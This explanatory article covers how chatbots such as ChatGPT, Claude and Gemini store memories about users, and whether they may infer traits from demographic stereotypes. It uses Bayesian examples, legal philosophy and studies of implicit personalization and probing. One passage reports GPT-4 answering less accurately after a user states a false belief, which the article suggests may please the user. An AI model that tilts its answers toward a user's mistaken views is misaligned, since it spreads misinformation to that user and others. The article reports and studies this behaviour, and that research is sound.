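# What a chatbot should remember about a user: conversational evidence and demographic stereotypes

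## How a chatbot remembers its user

Chatbot memory is information about a user that a chatbot stores and can use in later conversations. If a user mentions in March that they are learning Portuguese, they can ask for practice sentences in June and get them in Portuguese without naming the language again. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all have this kind of memory. Its purpose is personalization, which means changing an answer because of who the user is or what the user wants.

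Users rarely describe themselves to a chatbot, but they reveal facts about themselves while asking it to do things. Developers can limit the chatbot's memory to those facts, or they can also let it guess others from the user's age, gender, nationality or other group membership. Such a guess may be right for most of the group but wrong for this user. How much harm a wrong guess does depends partly on how the chatbot uses stored information in its answers.

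### The context window

These chatbots run on language models, programs that produce text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Apart from some randomness, each prediction depends on the model's parameters, which are set during training, and on the text that the surrounding software sends to the model with each request. The context window, which is the most text the model can take in at once, has to hold the company's standing instructions, any documents, the conversation so far and the user's latest message. Ordinary chatting does not change the parameters, so nothing carries over from earlier chats to a new one unless the software adds it to the context window. Memory is the stored text that the software uses for this purpose.

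The simplest way for a chatbot to remember a user is to copy every past chat into its context window, though commercial chatbots select what to include. In *PERSONAMEM-V2*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested models on full simulated histories of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the longer about the length of a novel. These histories fit in the window, but sending the full record with each request becomes less efficient as the record grows. Real histories are also noisy, because people test chatbots with hypothetical cases or paste in text somebody else wrote.

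### Four routes into the window

A user might ask a chatbot to polish an email inviting colleagues to a farewell lunch. One line reads, "I'll have the mildest dish on the menu, as always." Although the user is asking only for help with the writing, this line reveals a habit that would be useful to know the next time they want a dinner recipe. Jiang and colleagues use a similar example, in which a request to polish an email reveals the writer's dining habits. Such information can reach a later conversation in four ways.

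A saved note is a short statement, such as "prefers mild food", that the software stores separately from the chat. The chatbot can write one at the user's request or unprompted. Notes take up little room, so the software can load many at once.

A summary condenses many chats into one running text. Jiang and colleagues trained a model to keep such a text, and their notation shows the mechanism. They cut the history into chunks $C_1, \dots, C_T$, each standing for perhaps several days or weeks of use. At every step the model combines the current chunk with the previous memory to write a new memory, and at the end it answers the user's query $q$ from the final memory alone:

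$$M_i = f_\theta(C_i, M_{i-1}), \qquad \hat{y} = f_\theta(M_T, q)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the language model, $M_i$ the memory after chunk $i$, and $\hat{y}$ the answer. The memory holds about 2,000 tokens, a sixteenth of the 32,000-token history it replaces, so the model must choose what to keep before it sees the question. Each memory depends on earlier chunks only through the previous memory, so a detail dropped at one step is lost unless the user mentions it again. For example, if the lunch email is in the third chunk and $M_3$ contains nothing about food, the model cannot recall the mild dish when the user makes a dinner request in the tenth.

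Retrieval leaves the old chats unchanged. When a new request arrives, the software searches them for related passages and copies the best matches into the context window before the model answers. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The model can use only the passages that the search finds. If a request for dinner ideas doesn't match an email about a farewell lunch, the model answers without the line about the mildest dish.

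Finally, users can write standing instructions themselves. Google's older help page *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives the examples "Always give me vegetarian recipes" and "Remember that I don't own a car."

These routes differ in whether the model receives the user's own words. Instructions and retrieved passages preserve them, and a retrieved passage can also include the context, so the model may recognize that the remark came from an email about lunch. A note or summary written by a model contains a paraphrase. "The mildest dish, as always" might become "prefers mild food", "cannot tolerate spice", or "has a sensitive stomach", and a model that receives only the paraphrase in a later conversation cannot tell whether the user's words supported it.

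### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently moved in opposite directions. In 2024, ChatGPT's memory was a list of separate notes. According to OpenAI's June 2026 account, a first version of "dreaming" was added alongside the list in 2025, and the third version arrived in 2026. The technology site Thurrott describes dreaming as a background process that goes through the chat history and curates memories automatically. The old list tended to become outdated because users had to maintain it by hand, and its entries could contradict each other. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, the improved memory continually updates a broad summary of relevant context. Users can still return to the list where that option is available.

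Claude used to rely on a summary that was refreshed every 24 hours and supplied to each new standalone conversation. Only Enterprise plans still use that system, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. On other plans, Claude now saves separate topics during the chat. Anthropic's announcement of the change, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, gives the example of a project deadline that moves to September. The user mentions the change once, and Claude has the new date in the next conversation. Each topic is a short file that the user can open, correct or delete.

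Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) distinguishes the user's instructions, which remain until the user deletes them, from Memory, which uses past chats to generate "personalised insights". Some users can now view a summary of what Memory holds. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, reports that the feature groups personal details under background, relationships, work, interests and preferences, and keeps a history of changes. Google officially restricts it to adult subscribers in the United States, though Keverenge also found it working on a free account abroad.

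All three products also select information about the user when they answer. On paid plans, Claude can search past chats, and the conversation shows the search as a step with links to the chats it found. ChatGPT looks for earlier context when that context is likely to improve a response. In the example from OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, a user who once said they like Thai food may get an answer that reflects this when they ask what to have for lunch. Google's *Personal Intelligence* describes a similar step for Gemini, covering instructions, past chats and connected apps such as Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube. ChatGPT can also draw on Gmail where the user has connected it. The lunch email could therefore influence an answer even if its writer never pasted it into a chat, so these systems can use more than conversational evidence, meaning what a user has said or shown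 in conversation.

Chatbots differ in how much of their memory a user can check. Anthropic says that everything Claude remembers appears in its list of topics. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's memory summary may omit details, and that the sources displayed under an answer may not show everything that shaped the answer.

### Inferring, storing and acting

According to OpenAI, a good memory carries useful context forward, follows the user's preferences (such as a vegetarian diet) in later chats, and stays current, for example by updating a note about a planned party once the date has passed. The first and third criteria concern what the chatbot stores, and the second concerns how it uses what it stores. None of the three covers how the chatbot arrives at a claim about the user in the first place, a separate decision that can be wrong even when the chatbot stores and uses information well.

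Inferring means drawing a conclusion about the user. From the lunch email, a model might conclude that the user avoids hot food. The phrase "as always" is decent evidence for this because it describes a habit rather than one day's choice. But the user might have been polishing a colleague's email, and then the habit would be the colleague's. Jiang and colleagues included messages written by other people in their dataset because chatbots often mistake such messages for evidence about the user. A model could also infer too much from the line, for example that the user has a stomach complaint.

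Storing means keeping a conclusion about the user, or the text behind it, for later. A chatbot can infer something correctly without storing it. By default, Claude does not save information about topics such as health, race, religious beliefs, politics or gender identity, though users can switch this on. With Gemini's Memory on, Google may use sensitive information from a user's chats for personalization. A remark about the user's religion could therefore shape Gemini's later answers but leave no entry in Claude's memory, even if both models had inferred the same thing from it.

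Acting on information means letting it change an answer. The note about mild food should affect a curry recipe but not a birthday poem.

Memory controls that look similar in a settings menu can do different things. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" reduces future references to a fact but doesn't delete its source. Google lets users turn off personalization for a single Gemini chat, but it can still save that chat and use it to personalize another one. Pausing Claude's memory stops it from adding new entries or using old ones, without deleting the old ones.

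With notes and summaries, the model first infers what the email reveals, then saves the conclusion. With retrieval, the system stores the whole chat, and the model makes an inference only when a question makes it relevant. A bad inference from a retrieved passage therefore affects only one answer, and the model can reinterpret the passage next time, whereas a bad inference saved in a note can affect any chat that loads the note. A model can also guess something about the user within a single conversation and adjust its answer without storing anything, in which case a settings page that lists memories won't show the guess.

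### Evidence, stereotypes and Grundy

The instruction about vegetarian recipes states an explicit preference. The mildest dish shows an implicit one, which the user reveals through a task or habit without stating it. Jiang and colleagues focus on implicit preferences because most people treat chatbots as tools and reveal their tastes in passing. Both kinds count as conversational evidence.

A demographic attribute is a group membership such as age, gender, race, nationality or social class. Users sometimes disclose these attributes too. Suppose the writer of the lunch email mentioned in another chat that they are Korean. The chatbot can store this without guessing, but it would be guessing if it inferred that the user must like spicy food because Korean food has a reputation for heat. A stereotype, as used here, is a generalization about a group applied to one member without evidence about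 that member. In this case the email contradicts the stereotype, but if the user had never needed help with the email, nothing in the record would have contradicted it.

Programmers once built this sort of reasoning into software deliberately. In 1979 the computer scientist Elaine Rich described Grundy, a program that played the part of a librarian and recommended novels. Grundy asked new users to describe themselves in a few words. Some of those words triggered stereotypes, which in Rich's system were stored sets of traits that tend to occur together, each trait with a confidence rating. Grundy combined these sets into a model of the individual reader, recorded the reasons for each trait, and suggested a book. If the reader disliked the suggestion, Grundy asked why and revised the model.

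Rich used stereotypes because a librarian needs a starting point with a stranger, few people will sit through a long questionnaire, and a stereotype yields many plausible guesses from very little information. Rich meant these guesses as defaults that more specific evidence about the reader could override. When an entry in a modern chatbot's memory reads only "likes spicy food", with no confidence rating or reason, the chatbot in a later conversation cannot distinguish a default from something the user said.

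Jiang and colleagues write that a chatbot should remember what users have disclosed about themselves, openly or by implication, "rather than relying on static assumptions or stereotypes derived solely from demographic attributes." This is the premise of their dataset, whose simulated users have some preferences that fit common assumptions about their group and others that contradict them. Under this principle, the chatbot should clearly remember the Korean user's mild dish and not a presumed taste for chilli. Other cases are less clear. The word "solely" rules out conclusions based on nationality alone, but it does not settle how much nationality may count once the user has also asked for a kimchi recipe. Grundy's defaults were also not really "static", since they changed as the reader responded, so Rich might have accepted the sentence as written.

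## Group statistics or individual evidence: the arguments

The main objection to the principle is that group membership is evidence, and ignoring it makes a chatbot's guesses less accurate. Suppose 60% of a group like spicy food, compared with 40% of people in general. A chatbot that knows a user belongs to the group will, on average, guess the user's taste less accurately if it ignores the figure. The objection does not depend on hostility towards the group or a false belief about it.

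Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect. A base rate is the share of a population that has some property. Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, takes an example from a manual for CIA analysts. A fighter plane attacks an American reconnaissance mission at twilight, and the pilot identifies it as Cambodian. In tests, this pilot tells Cambodian from Vietnamese fighters correctly 80% of the time, but 85% of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese. The chance that the plane was Cambodian is 41%, though many people put it at around 80%. Out of 100 planes, the pilot would correctly identify 12 of the 15 Cambodian ones and mistake 17 of the 85 Vietnamese ones for Cambodian, so only 12 of the 29 planes identified as Cambodian would be Cambodian.

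### One remark against a group figure

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine a base rate with new evidence. Suppose that out of 1,000 members of the group, 600 like spicy food and 400 don't. Suppose also that 1% of those who like it, and 10% of those who don't, would write in an email they want polished that they always have the mildest dish. (All the figures about food here are invented.) Then 6 people who like spicy food and 40 who don't would write that line, so the chance that its writer likes spicy food is 6 in 46, or about 13%.

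Using the general figure, 400 people out of 1,000 like spicy food and 600 don't. Of these, 4 who like it and 60 who don't would write the line, so the chance that someone who writes it likes spicy food falls to 4 in 64, or about 6%.

Only the ratio between the two rates of writing the line matters, so statisticians often state the rule in odds:

$$\frac{P(L\mid E)}{P(\text{not }L\mid E)}=\frac{P(L)}{P(\text{not }L)}\times\frac{P(E\mid L)}{P(E\mid \text{not }L)}$$

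Here $L$ means that the user likes spicy food, $E$ is the remark, and $P(L\mid E)$ is the probability of $L$ given $E$. For a group member, the starting odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Someone who dislikes spicy food is ten times as likely to make the remark, so it cuts the odds to 0.15, which is a probability of 0.15/1.15, or 13% again.

Before the email, the group figure and the general figure were 20 percentage points apart. One remark has reduced the gap to 7 points, and a sensible chatbot would now suggest a mild dish whichever figure it started from. The accuracy objection is therefore sound, but it is strongest before the user has revealed anything. Weak evidence leaves more of the gap. If the remark were only twice as likely to come from someone who dislikes spicy food as from someone who likes it, the two estimates would be 43% and 25%, still 18 points apart.

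People can also make the opposite mistake and rely on the base rate when they have better evidence. Gendler describes how the historian John Hope Franklin hosted a dinner in 1995 at the Cosmos Club in Washington, where he was one of very few black members. A woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Nearly all the club's attendants were black, so she had not ignored the base rate, and Gendler allows that her assumption might have been rational. But all the attendants wore uniforms, as Franklin told her, and he was in a suit. Even if black attendants had outnumbered black members by fifty to one, and one attendant in a thousand had been out of uniform, the chance that a black man in a suit worked there would have been about 5%.

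### Guessing the group as well

So far the chatbot has known which group the user belongs to. Often it would have to guess that too, from a name or a turn of phrase. Suppose a cue makes it 40% likely that the user belongs to the group, and tells the chatbot nothing else about the user's taste. The new estimate is an average of the figures for members and non-members, weighted by how likely each is:

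$$0.4\times 0.60+0.6\times 0.40=0.48$$

The estimate rises from 40% to 48%, which is still too low to make a hot dish the better guess. The chatbot has speculated about the user's ethnicity and would still recommend the same dinner.

| What the chatbot knows about the group | Chance that the user likes spicy food | After the remark about the mildest dish |
|---|---|---|
| The user belongs to it | 60% | 13% |
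| A cue makes membership 40% likely | 48% | 8% |
| Nothing | 40% | 6% |

The 48% is slightly high because it applies the overall rate of 40% to people outside the group, which is accurate only if the group is a small share of the population. If the group were a fifth of the population, the rate among everyone else would have to be 35% for the overall rate to be 40%, and the estimate would be 45%.

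The table also depends on assumptions of independence. One is that the remark is equally informative whichever group its writer belongs to. But "mild" is a relative word, and in a group used to very hot food, someone who orders the mildest dish may still enjoy more chilli than most people. The chatbot would then need to know the group to interpret the remark correctly. Another assumption is that the cue is evidence of taste only because it indicates group membership. That may be roughly true of a surname, but it is false of a request for a kimchi recipe, because people who ask for spicy recipes tend to like spicy food whatever their nationality. The chatbot can therefore use the request directly, without considering nationality.

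Several remarks together may also be weaker evidence than they seem. Two emails about the same lunch are hardly more informative than one. The user also might not have written the email. If other people with ordinary tastes wrote three in ten of the emails that users paste in, the tenfold ratio would shrink to about 3.4, and the estimates after the remark would be 31% for a group member and 16% for anyone else.

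The 60% figure also needs checking, because a chatbot is more likely to have picked up a group's reputation than a survey of its members. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, notes that stereotypes are usually generic statements such as "women are empathetic", which contain no "most" or "all". Beeghly describes a theory on which some of these statements are true as long as group members have the trait more often than other people do. "This group likes spicy food" could then be true if 45% of the group like it, compared with 40% of everyone. A chatbot that took the sentence to mean "most of them do", and so assumed that each member likes spicy food, would be wrong about 55% of the group.

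### Who gets the wrong dinner

An average error rate does not show how the errors are distributed. If a chatbot always suggests hot food to members of the group, it disappoints 40 in every 100, compared with 60 if it goes by the general figure and always suggests mild food. Using the group statistic reduces the number of mistakes, but the same 40 people are disappointed every time. After ten dinner requests from each of the 100 members, those 40 have received all 400 unsuitable suggestions. If the same number of errors had been spread at random, each member would have received about four.

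A chatbot that offered members hot food six times in ten would spread the errors out, but it would make 48 mistakes per 100 suggestions instead of 40. With evidence about the person, the chatbot can avoid this trade-off by finding out which members are among the 40.

A default drawn from the general population also fails the same people repeatedly, but errors from group statistics fall on people with anti-stereotypical preferences, meaning preferences that run against what others commonly assume of their group. Such a person may have met the same assumption from waiters, colleagues and in-laws, so a mistake that is minor on its own adds to the rest. The chatbot might also guess their taste in music and holidays the same way.

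### The taxi and the cold chicken

Philosophers of law have long discussed a case that uses the same percentage. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, Thomson (1986) imagines a Mrs. Smith who swerves to avoid a weaving taxi, crashes and breaks both legs. She could not see the taxi's colour, but Red Cab operated 60% of the taxis in town that night. To win a civil suit, she need only show that her claim is more probable than not, and 60% appears to meet that standard. Yet most people feel uncomfortable about making Red Cab pay.

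Thomson suggests that they want evidence with a causal connection to the fact in dispute, which lawyers call individualized evidence. If a witness reported that the taxi looked red, its being red would explain the report. If Red Cab had thrown a party for its drivers that evening and the party had turned into a drunken brawl, this would explain why one of its taxis was weaving. The share of red taxis in town has no such connection to the accident. Thomson accepts that an eyewitness can be a worse guide than a statistic, but she objects that a jury relying on the 60% would be right only by luck.

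By this test, the line about the mildest dish is individualized evidence, since a dislike of spicy food would explain why the user wrote it. Nationality is harder to classify. Growing up with a cuisine can give someone a taste for it, so a user who mentions the stews their grandmother cooked every week has given evidence like the drivers' party. Nationality alone is closer to the count of taxis. Thomson also accepts that a statistic can be individualized evidence. If an employer's workforce differs sharply in racial composition from the local population, the difference is evidence of an intention to discriminate, which would also explain why the employer turned down a particular applicant. The causal distinction therefore does not exactly match the one between what a user has said and what is true of the user's group.

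Thomson's view of what people may assert applies more directly to memory. Someone who says "I know there's cold chicken in the icebox" invites the listener to rely on it. This is acceptable when a mistake would only mean a wasted walk to the kitchen, but the more the listener stands to lose, the more carefully the speaker should check. The speaker can also say something weaker, such as "it's highly probable", which does not invite the same reliance. A saved note that reads "likes spicy food" is like the unqualified assertion, while suggesting a hot dish alongside a mild one is closer to the weaker statement.

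Blome-Tillmann offers counterexamples to the causal account in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law*, and argues that the account implausibly rules out wrongful convictions in which nobody was at fault. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* (2025) examines lawsuits over harmful substances, where bare statistics can be enough to establish liability. A person who falls ill after exposure to a chemical may have no way to prove what caused their own case. A chatbot planning dinner, however, can usually get evidence about the user by asking.

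### What treating someone as an individual requires

People often object that stereotyping fails to treat them as individuals. This objection is too strict if it means that nobody should ever judge anyone by group membership. Beeghly describes a five-year-old who loses her mother in a grocery store, sees a person in an official-looking uniform and expects them to help. The girl has done nothing wrong by judging that person by their group.

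The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposes a narrower definition, which Beeghly quotes. Treating a person as an individual means basing one's treatment of them on "all relevant information, statistical or non-statistical", that is reasonably available. This definition supports the accuracy objection as much as it supports the principle. The chatbot has to use both the lunch email and any relevant group statistic, so it would fail to treat the user as an individual if it ignored the 60%.

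Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, bases the requirement on autonomy, a person's capacity to shape their own life. In Beeghly's summary, Eidelson sets two conditions. Anyone judging a person must give reasonable weight to relevant and reasonably available evidence of how that person has used this capacity. They must also avoid predicting the person's choices in a way that disparages that person's ability to choose. Beeghly illustrates the second condition with a guest who predicts that a woman at a party will pick up a baby. The prediction violates the condition if the guest thinks biology compels women to love babies, but it need not if the guest thinks only that women tend to love them.

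Neither condition forbids using group facts. Eidelson's *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* applies the account to American constitutional law and concludes that respect may require people to consider certain facts but never requires them to exclude true and relevant ones. On this view, a racial inference becomes disrespectful when it leads someone to neglect evidence of the person's own choices. Respect can even require attention to race. If bias has distorted the measures a college uses for admissions, an assessor who ignores race will misjudge what an applicant has achieved.

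Eidelson's position fits the word "solely" in Jiang and colleagues' sentence well. It is an objection to drawing a conclusion from nationality while disregarding the email, and a much weaker objection to guessing from nationality when there is no other evidence. It also applies more strongly to some preferences than to others. Becoming vegetarian on principle is a choice that shapes a person's life, whereas a low tolerance for chilli may not be a choice.

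Both definitions depend on what information is "reasonably available", and Beeghly argues that this makes the first one too lenient. Beeghly's example is a man raised in a closed sect who rides past a gay rights protest and silently condemns the protesters as degenerates. He may have used all the information available to him, but he has still stereotyped them wrongfully. The same phrase sets a high standard for a chatbot with memory. A stranger at a party may have only an accent to go on, but a chatbot may be able to search months of conversation before it answers, and the more it stores about a user, the less excuse it has for judging the user by their group.

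### Can an accurate guess wrong someone?

Basu, in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, considers a waiter called Spencer who has read studies finding that black diners in the United States tip less on average than white diners. He believes that a black customer will tip badly, and insists that he is only following the evidence. Basu argues that the belief itself can wrong the customer, even if it is well supported and Spencer never acts on it. Racist institutions have shaped the world that the statistics describe, so there can be plenty of evidence for beliefs that people still owe it to each other not to hold. Many philosophers would instead look for the wrong in something Spencer does, such as giving the customer worse service.

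In *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, Enoch and Spectre reject the idea that beliefs can wrong people ("doxastic" means "to do with belief"). They distinguish this idea from moral encroachment, the more modest view that moral stakes can affect how much evidence a belief needs to be justified. The modest view is close to Thomson's point about the chicken, and it is enough to support a rule that a chatbot should have better evidence to save a claim that would insult or harm the user if false than to save a claim about pasta. Basu's stronger view is harder to apply to chatbot memory, because it concerns what people owe one another and a line in a memory file is not obviously a belief. Still, a user who found "probably a poor tipper" on their memory page might well feel wronged even if the chatbot had never used it.

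If Basu is right, accuracy and morality can conflict, and Gendler thinks this leaves people worse off whichever they favor. Someone who disavows the racial categories that structure their society can either fail to register certain true regularities, which makes their judgments worse, or register them and then use mental effort to control the resulting associations. *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk* quotes what Gendler calls "the sad conclusion", that living in such a society "appears to make it impossible to be both rational and equitable", and tries to answer it.

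According to other replies, the choice may not be so stark. *Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* (2017) argues that people do not activate everything they have stored in memory, and that they can arrange their surroundings to avoid triggering the biased association. *Stereotyping, Rationality, & the Cognitive Architecture of Virtue* adds that erasing knowledge of stereotypes would be a mistake, since people who did not know them could not recognize when others are harmed by them.

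Gendler's worry about mental effort concerns human minds, but these replies are also relevant to software. Developers can stop a model from saving guesses based on nationality to a user's memory, while still letting it use what it learned in training about cuisines and nationalities when someone asks about Korean food. The association may still affect the model's answers, because a model can adapt to a user's identity even when that identity isn't stored.

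### Jin and colleagues' questions for developers

Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, offer developers a way to decide when a model may infer who the user is. Their opening example is the question "What color is a football?" The spelling "color" suggests an American user, for whom a football is brown, while "colour" suggests a British user, whose football is usually black and white. They define implicit personalization as a model adapting to an identity it has inferred from cues without being told. They regard it as neither good nor bad in itself, and recommend judging each application separately by comparing the model's answers with and without the inference.

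Their questions come from three traditions in moral philosophy. The consequentialist question is whether the adapted answer does more good, for the user and for everyone else, in the short and the long term. The deontological question, based on duties and rules, is whether using this kind of background for this purpose breaks a law or regulation, for instance on privacy or discrimination. The contractualist questions, based on what people could agree on, are whether the community would accept the practice after discussing it, and whether users know about it and have consented. They add in an appendix that if the system stores the inferred background after the conversation, developers must also consider who could access it and what they might use it for.

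Jin and colleagues tried the approach on three applications, using GPT-4 and several other models that are now old. In each application, they changed a cue to the user's background and compared the answers. When they switched between American and British vocabulary in questions where the two cultures differ, all seven models adapted their answers, which Jin and colleagues count as good for the user.

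Next they asked for essays, with prompts in standard American English, African-American English and the English of second-language learners. Worse essays for either of the last two groups would be clearly unjust. They conclude that only one model, Alpaca, treated the groups differently. That looks too favourable, because their p-values for five of the other six models also meet their stated threshold for significance. The differences varied in direction, however, and some models wrote better essays for the nonstandard prompts.

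In the remaining application, a user states a belief, for example that the earth is flat, and then asks an unrelated question, such as whether vaccination causes autism. GPT-4's accuracy was about 7 points lower after a false belief than after a true one. Agreement may please the user at the time, while the misinformation harms them and others later. The belief was not demographic information, and the user had stated it openly, so a chatbot can use only conversational evidence and still use it badly.

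Guessing a user's ethnicity from a surname to choose a dinner does poorly on these questions. In the worked example, the guess did not change the dish, so it had no benefit. Privacy and discrimination rules often cover ethnicity, and few users would expect a recipe request to prompt the guess. Adapting to a user's spelling raises far fewer problems. Jin and colleagues do not say what to do when the answers conflict, as with a user who would happily consent to flattery. They leave such cases to guidelines the community would have to work out.

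### Cases where group facts matter

Medicine is the clearest case for using group facts. Puddifoot (2019) describes a dilemma that several philosophers have seen in implicit bias, in which people who choose to respond in an egalitarian way can make judgments that do not reflect how traits are distributed across a population. In health care, such a judgment can lead to a missed diagnosis. Suppose a disease affects 1% of people over 60 and 0.1% of people under 30, and a symptom is ten times as likely in people with the disease as in people without it. By Bayes' rule, an older person with the symptom has about a 9% chance of having the disease, and a younger person about 1%. The symptom is as strong a piece of evidence as the remark about the mildest dish, but here the group figure can determine whether the user should see a doctor this week.

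The stakes also differ. In Thomson's terms, the user stands to lose far more if the chatbot omits a real risk than if it mentions one that doesn't apply. The chatbot can also explain that the symptom is more worrying after 60 without making any claim about the user. If age matters and the user hasn't mentioned it, the chatbot should ask, because a guess from writing style is poor grounds for reassurance.

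A user's age matters because there is a duty to protect children. Suppose that giving a child adult material would do twenty times as much harm as wrongly restricting an adult. Caution is then the better policy whenever the chance that the user is a child exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. A chatbot could reasonably act on such a weak suspicion, but it would have no grounds for saving "is a child" as a fact, and even less for assuming that the user likes dinosaurs. Here too, the errors affect the same people, such as adults who use simple sentences because they are writing in a second language, and they need some way to correct the mistake.

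A stated cultural identity counts as conversational evidence, so the principle does not exclude it. If a user writes that they are Korean and want to cook what their family would eat at Chuseok, the autumn harvest festival, a chatbot that ignored their nationality would be of little use. People sometimes want others to notice their group. Beeghly cites Barbara Gittings, who picketed for gay rights in the 1960s and wanted people to see that she was a lesbian. How a chatbot should use an identity depends on why the user mentioned it. Someone who mentions their nationality while asking about a visa has given the chatbot a reason to find the right consulate's rules, but hardly any reason to base meal suggestions on it.

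In a first conversation, a chatbot may have no evidence about the user. Elaine Rich gave Grundy its stereotypes for this situation, and Lippert-Rasmussen's definition would permit a guess from group membership if nothing better were available. The general figure of 40% is also a group statistic, taken from a larger group, so relying on it instead is not neutral. A chatbot can often avoid guessing by offering a range of options, such as a curry recipe with the chilli served separately.

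The chatbot can also ask the user, which takes one line of text and gives it better information. Whether the question is worth the interruption depends on how likely the chatbot is to guess wrong and how much a wrong guess would matter. Without evidence, the better guess about spice is wrong 40% of the time. After the lunch email, the chance of error is at most 13%, so a question would save the user much less trouble. For a possible nut allergy, even a 1% chance of error would justify asking. Asking is more worthwhile if the chatbot remembers the answer, because it can use it for every later dinner.

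Rich was right that few people will sit through a long questionnaire, so a chatbot should ask only about guesses that would change its answer. It should also leave the stereotype out of the question. "How hot do you like your food?" could be put to anyone, whereas "Since you're Korean, shall I make it extra spicy?" starts from the stereotype and leaves the user to correct it.

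## How models guess a user's identity from conversation

A user's nationality can affect a model's answer to a question about spice even when the question doesn't mention nationality. Jin and colleagues described this as implicit personalization. Some researchers study it by looking inside models for a representation of the user's group, and others compare the answers that different users receive. The results depend heavily on the kind of cue and on how much of the user's conversation the model sees.

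### Scripted users

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) scripted the user's side of 14,000 conversations, because in real conversations it is hard to separate a user's interests from what they say about themselves. Each starts with an introduction, followed by six requests for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The requests come from templates such as "I am really into {}. Do you have any recommendations?", with a different item in the gap each time.

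They collected 404 items linked to particular groups, such as miso soup for Asian users and beer for men, mostly from 141 social science articles. Some are stereotypes, and others are actual preferences that researchers had found in the group. A few neutral items, such as bread and water, have no link to any group.

The scripts cover 13 groups: four age bands, three genders, four races (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White), and high and low socio-economic status. Non-binary users have no stereotyped items because the researchers found none for these topics. The conversations fall into four types:

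| | Neutral topics | Stereotyped topics |
|---|---|---|
| User states no identity | 250 | 3,000 |
| User states an identity | 3,250 | 7,500, with topics linked to a different group |

Three small models from 2024 generated the replies: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. All three are open, so researchers can download them and inspect their internal calculations.

### Probes and surprisal

The simplest way to test what a model has guessed about a user is to ask it. After the conversation, the scripted user asked a direct question, such as "What is my race?", or an indirect one, such as a request for a story about attending a festival from "my culture". The researchers counted how often the answer named only the group of interest.

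A model may also carry information about the user that it never puts into words. As it processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads these numbers. It gives each group $g$ a score,

$$s_g = w_g \cdot h + b_g$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w_g$ is a list of weights for the group, and $b_g$ is a constant. The probe picks the group with the highest score.

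Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their probes only on introductions. Some stated an identity, and others were plain greetings labelled "no information". After each introduction, the researchers added the unfinished sentence "I think the race of this user is" (or the age, gender or socio-economic status) and recorded the model's activations at that point. Probes on the later layers classified the introductions with 100% accuracy. The researchers then applied the probes to conversations in progress.

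Their other internal measure was surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a word. In bits, a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1, and one with a probability of one eighth has a surprisal of 3. The researchers compared the surprisal of words for each group after the same unfinished sentence. One group's word is always the most likely, even when the model has no evidence about the user. In Llama, for instance, a word for a woman had the lowest surprisal of the gender terms in every neutral conversation. Surprisal is therefore informative only when it changes between neutral and stereotyped conversations.

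### What the models said and what the probes found

The models mostly retained a user's stated identity after the conversation moved to neutral topics. The accuracy of Llama's probes was still at least 90% after six requests, while OLMo's fell to 67% for age. At the end of the conversation, Gemma's probe still identified the user's stated race almost every time, but Gemma answered "What is my race?" correctly only 41% of the time, down from 94%.

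When users stated no identity, answers to direct questions gave almost nothing away. However stereotyped the topics had been, the models named the matching group in no more than about 2% of answers. The other measures often changed a great deal, as the figures for Asian users show:

| Model | Probe classifies user as Asian: neutral topics | Stereotypically Asian topics | Indirect answers name only this group: neutral topics | Stereotypically Asian topics |
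|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.4% | 98.8% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 24.6% | 2.1% | 25.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 2.9% | 4.5% |

A user who asked Llama what race it had inferred for them would have learned nothing, but a festival story written at their request could include Korean street food and K-pop. In Gemma, the probe result was almost unanimous but hardly ever showed up in an answer. The count may miss some effects because it covers only answers that name a group. When users had said they were Asian, Gemma sometimes wrote about the lunar new year without mentioning their race, and the researchers did not count those answers.

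Gemma's probes gave confident results even in neutral conversations, which held no clues to the user's identity. They classified the user as either a man or a woman about 96% of the time, and they classified nearly every user as a child. Their training examples for the "no information" class were short greetings, so they may have treated any longer conversation as unlike that class. The rise from 7.4% to 98.8% is therefore good evidence that the topics changed Gemma's activations in a direction associated with Asian users, but weaker evidence that Gemma inferred that the user was Asian.

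### When the user has already said who they are

The 7,500 conversations in which a user's stated identity conflicts with the stereotypes attached to their topics are a harder test, because the model doesn't have to guess the identity. For example, a user says he is a man and then asks about clothing design. In Gemma, the probe classified men with stereotypically female interests as women 41% of the time, and women with stereotypically male interests as men 29% of the time. Llama did better on race but not on gender, and its probe assigned the wrong gender in up to 39% of conversations.

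Stereotypes also affected some of the answers. Gemma's indirect answers named only the stereotyped gender in 8% to 26% of cases, depending on the pair of genders, and the results were worst for non-binary users. Stating an identity once at the start of a chat therefore does not guarantee that a model will keep to it. In these cases the stereotype overrode what the user had said, which even Elaine Rich's Grundy was designed to prevent.

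Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried to correct the models by steering, which means changing a model's activations while it writes. They took the probe's weights for the group the user had stated and added them to the activations in ten of the later layers:

$$h' = h + N w_g$$

The number $N$ sets the strength, and they chose it separately for each model. With the right $N$, the stated group had the lowest surprisal in more than 77% of the clashing conversations, and for many groups in all of them. The models also named the stated group more often in their answers. Setting $N$ too high ruined the text, to the point that an answer consisted only of the group's name.

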